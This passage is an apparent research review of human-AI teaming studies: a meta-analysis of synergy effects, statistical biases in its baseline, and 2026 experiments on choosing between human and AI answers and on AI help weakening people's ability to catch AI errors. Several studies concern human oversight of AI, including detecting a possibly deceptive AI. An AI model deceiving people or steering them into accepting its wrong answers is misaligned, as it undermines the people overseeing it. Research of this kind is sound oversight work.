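The average loss of 0.23 is small compared with the differences between experiments. Chance differences between participants explain only about 2% of the variation in the results. Where the AI was stronger, the effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1 around their average. If these effects follow a bell curve, the combination beat the AI in roughly a third of these cases. Synergy with a stronger AI is therefore quite possible, though some of the apparent successes may come from test questions that happened to favor the combination.

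Creative tasks such as writing averaged 0.19 and decisions averaged −0.27, a statistically significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. But only 34 comparisons involved creative tasks, and people seem to have been stronger than the AI in many of them, since the combination beat people alone by 0.52 and the AI alone by 1.07. The advantage may therefore have less to do with creativity than with the weakness of the AI.

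Several features that researchers often study made no significant difference on average, including whether the AI explained its answer, whether it showed its confidence, and whether the participants were experts.

Three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. In one, an AI sorted the images on which its predicted accuracy was higher than a person's, and people sorted the rest. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In another, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on its analysis of a patient, and the AI then made the final assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% without the feedback and 75% for the therapists. In both experiments, people improved the results of a more accurate AI without having the final say. In the third, people edited summaries written by an AI, and the results were slightly worse than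 the summaries people wrote alone. Three experiments are too few to show that dividing the work is generally better.

### Comparing with the better of two noisy scores

The test for synergy is slightly biased against the combination, because researchers choose the better party as the baseline after seeing the scores. Suppose a person, an AI, and the two together would each get 70% right in the long run. On a test of 15 images, the AI's score will typically be off by about 12 points in either direction. Even if the person scores exactly 70%, the baseline will average almost 75%, because it will be the AI's score whenever that is above 70% and the person's score otherwise. On average, the combination will appear to lose nearly five points. With 500 images, the bias is less than one point.

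The meta-analysis included experiments with test sets of both sizes. Its statistical model accounts for differences between participants but not for luck in the choice of images. The bias is smaller if people follow the AI's advice, because that luck then affects the combination's score in much the same way as the AI's.

This bias is largest when the person and the AI are about equally good, and it almost disappears when one is far better. It probably exaggerates the loss of 0.54 a little, since some AIs counted as stronger only because they had easy questions, but it is unlikely to explain the whole loss. In the dermatology trial, for example, the doctors' final answers were worse than the AI's on the same questions, and counts of their good and bad overrides showed why. Because of the same bias, the gain of 0.46 where people were stronger is, if anything, too low.

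### Rare but costly errors

An average can also hide the errors that matter most. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the meta-analysis, one referee argued that hospitals and courts keep people involved mainly to prevent rare failures, and that an error rate of even 0.1% can cripple a software system. In reply, the researchers added a discussion of such errors and recommended scores that weight each kind of error by the harm it causes.

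The objection is sound, since overrides can lower accuracy and still do more good than harm. But the referee offered no evidence that people catch rare errors, and most experiments are too small to test this. An error that occurs once in a thousand cases has an 82% chance of not appearing in a test of 200.

Another referee objected to calling it "weak synergy" when people do better with an AI than without it, because a word processor would also meet that standard. The researchers changed the term to "augmentation".

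### Older and newer AI

Margondai and colleagues caution that most of the pooled experiments used simple systems that predate today's leading language models. The results improved over the period. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect in either direction.

| Year | Combination compared with the better of the two | With people alone | With AI alone |
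|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.56 | 0.64 | −0.21 |
| 2021 | −0.47 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| 2022 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 2023 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may have become better at designing for synergy. Another possible explanation is that the later experiments used tasks on which the AI had less of a lead. The last two columns show that in 2020 and 2021, the combination beat people but not the AI, so the AI was usually stronger. In the next two years, the combination beat both by similar amounts, so people and AI must have been closer to equal. A smaller AI lead may also explain why results were better with deep learning (−0.02) than with simpler models (−0.59), because the deep-learning systems were weaker relative to the people in their experiments.

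The follow-up survey by Vaccaro and colleagues, published in October 2026, covers mostly generative AI and found almost the same pattern. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the earlier one, so the loss has not clearly grown, but it persists with newer AI.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the average is discouraging because the researchers who designed the experiments gave too little attention to how people learn. This is plausible, since participants who never find out whether the AI was right have little chance to learn when to override it.

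*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) is also a direct counterexample. OpenAI's GPT-4o alone got 71% of questions right, more than the average person, and people working with it did better still. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they were doing more than copying its answers. The paper attributes this to people drawing useful material out of the model and checking it for errors.

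### Choosing between human and AI answers

Two studies from 2026 collected answers from people and newer AI models separately, then tested whether a program could choose between them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 people recruited online. The questions covered science, facts, long texts and detecting deception. At least three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

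On the 952 test questions, the people were right 49.9% of the time and the AI 68.9%. The best rule for choosing between their answers, based on how confident each side was, scored 69.3%. That is 0.4 points better than the AI alone, or about four questions. The researchers estimated that the study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it cannot show whether the gain was real.

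The people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have scored about 78%. But the AI was right and the people wrong on about 28%. To improve accuracy, a cue for overriding the AI would have had to be more than three times as common in the first group of questions as in the second. The AI's confidence was too weak a cue. On the deception questions, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The rules used the AI's answer for at least 93% of all questions.

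Shi and colleagues had a more favorable starting point because the people and the AI in their study were almost equally accurate. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether a robot's plan is dangerous or whether a chatbot is lying. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3%. Opportunity was 12.7%, risk was 15.5%, and an oracle would have scored 78.0%. A cue only 1.2 times as common in opportunity cases as in risk cases would have been enough to improve on Sonnet.

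Even so, the selection rules averaged 0.3 points below the better single source across 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. The researchers had used the test results to pick the best rule for each combination, which should have made the rules look better than they were. But the standard was strict, because the better source could be the people on one data set and the AI on another, and a real organization would not know in advance which to use.

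Confidence again gave too little information about which answers were right. If one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet are picked at random, the right one has the higher stated confidence 73% of the time. For the human groups, whose confidence was measured by how much their members agreed, the figure was 64%. The researchers also trained programs to predict errors from the internal activity of a small open model, Qwen 3.5, but none improved results consistently.

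### Why AI help made errors harder to catch

Shi and colleagues also tested whether AI help made people better at the task. In one condition, Sonnet gave people up to three possible answers, each with a short justification. In another, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller parts, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

| | Sonnet's suggested answers | Gemini's split questions |
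|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy on all questions, without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| With help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| People's accuracy where that AI was wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| With help | 20.6% | 21.8% |

The help made people more accurate where the AI was right and less accurate where it was wrong. Judged on augmentation alone, Gemini's help would count as a modest success, but it made people much less useful for overseeing the AI. With Sonnet's suggestions, opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7%, so even an oracle would have scored only about 72%.

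Sonnet's suggestions often included the right answer when its first choice was wrong, but people rarely picked it. Among those who chose one of the suggestions in such cases, only 11% picked the right one on a set of questions about lying, and 16% on a set about emotional conversations. Random guessing among the three suggestions would have done better. The suggestions appeared in random order and without Sonnet's ranking, so people apparently found the wrong answer convincing without knowing it was Sonnet's first choice.

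Gemini's method was supposed to leave the difficult parts to people, but it seldom did. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself, and in 86.5% of sessions it left no part blank. People therefore spent most of their time reviewing Gemini's answers instead of contributing their own.

Some of the harm also came from poor advice. Neither assistant could search the web, but the versions that answered alone could on two of the data sets. On one of these, a set of factual questions, Sonnet's suggestions lowered people's accuracy by 26 points. The study did not establish random assignment, so the people in each condition may also have differed.

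Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem. They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose by 17 points where the AI was right but by only 5 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

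Splitting the questions failed for a different reason when the task was to detect deception. If an AI that might be deceptive was talking about gardening, GPT-5-mini produced a list of questions about gardening. The list never included a question about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so people had no chance to judge that.

Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, or giving them evidence without a conclusion. They cite an earlier study by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on the AI more sensibly when they saw its search results but not its verdict.

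### When confidence identifies the AI's errors

People can improve a stronger AI's answers if its confidence drops when it is wrong. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with 110 people who watched colored dots move across a screen and judged which of four colors was most common. After answering, each person saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence and could change their own answer. The correct answer then appeared, so over 100 rounds people could learn how far to trust the AI.

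The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five AIs. The second column of the table gives the chance that the AI was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one, so 50% means its confidence did not help distinguish the two.

| AI's accuracy | Right answer had higher confidence | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
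| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

With the best confidence signal, people who were right 53% of the time added 12 points to the accuracy of an AI that was right 66% of the time. An AI that was only 55% accurate led to equally good final answers, because people could tell when to ignore it. Displaying an AI's confidence helps only if the number is lower for wrong answers. Many systems in the meta-analysis may have had poor confidence signals, which may explain why showing confidence made no significant difference there.

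The size of the gain probably does not carry over to current AI. The researchers generated the confidence scores artificially, and the 99% figure is far above Sonnet's 73%. When the figure was 76% in the experiment, the gain over the AI's own accuracy was only three points.

As an AI becomes more accurate, its confidence must also separate wrong answers from right ones more sharply to help a person decide when to step in. With the 99% accurate AI and the 75% accurate person considered earlier, low confidence would have to be more than 33 times as common among the AI's wrong answers as among its right ones, even if their errors were independent. If the AI is usually confident when it is wrong, the person cannot rely on its confidence to decide when to step in.

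### How the choice of data sets affects the results

The 12.7% opportunity that Shi and colleagues found applies only to tasks that AI has not mastered, because they excluded the others. They first tested a model on 100 to 200 questions from each candidate data set and kept only sets on which it scored below 70%. They rejected a test of finding hidden backdoors in code, where it scored 95.8%, and one on cheating by AI systems, where it scored 96%. High AI scores were the most common reason for rejecting a data set.

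Xu and colleagues likewise left a set of factual questions out of their combined results because GPT-5-mini had answered 98.3% of them correctly. People answered 81.7% correctly. These choices make sense for researchers developing ways to combine answers, since a nearly perfect AI leaves little to improve. But they make people look more useful than they would be on a representative sample of tasks.

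The rejected data sets show how much this could matter. Suppose an AI is right 96% of the time, and people are as accurate as they were with Sonnet, both on questions the AI gets right and on those it gets wrong. Opportunity would fall from 12.7% to 1.5%, while risk would rise from 15.5% to about 23%. For overriding the AI on a cue to break even, the cue would have to be about 15 times as common in opportunity cases as in risk cases, compared with 1.2 times for Sonnet.

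Some of the measured opportunity may also come from mistakes in the answer key, because Shi and colleagues accepted data sets whose answers were at least 90% accurate. If the key is wrong and a person makes the same mistake, the person appears to correct an AI that was right.

Other study design choices could make people look less useful. One referee quoted in Nature Human Behaviour suspected that researchers tend to study tasks that AI performs well on, which would make synergy harder to find. Both 2026 studies also recruited people online rather than seeking experts in each subject. In the study by Xu and colleagues, participants correctly answered 44% of a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 68% for GPT-5-mini. Scientists in the relevant fields might have corrected many more of the model's errors.
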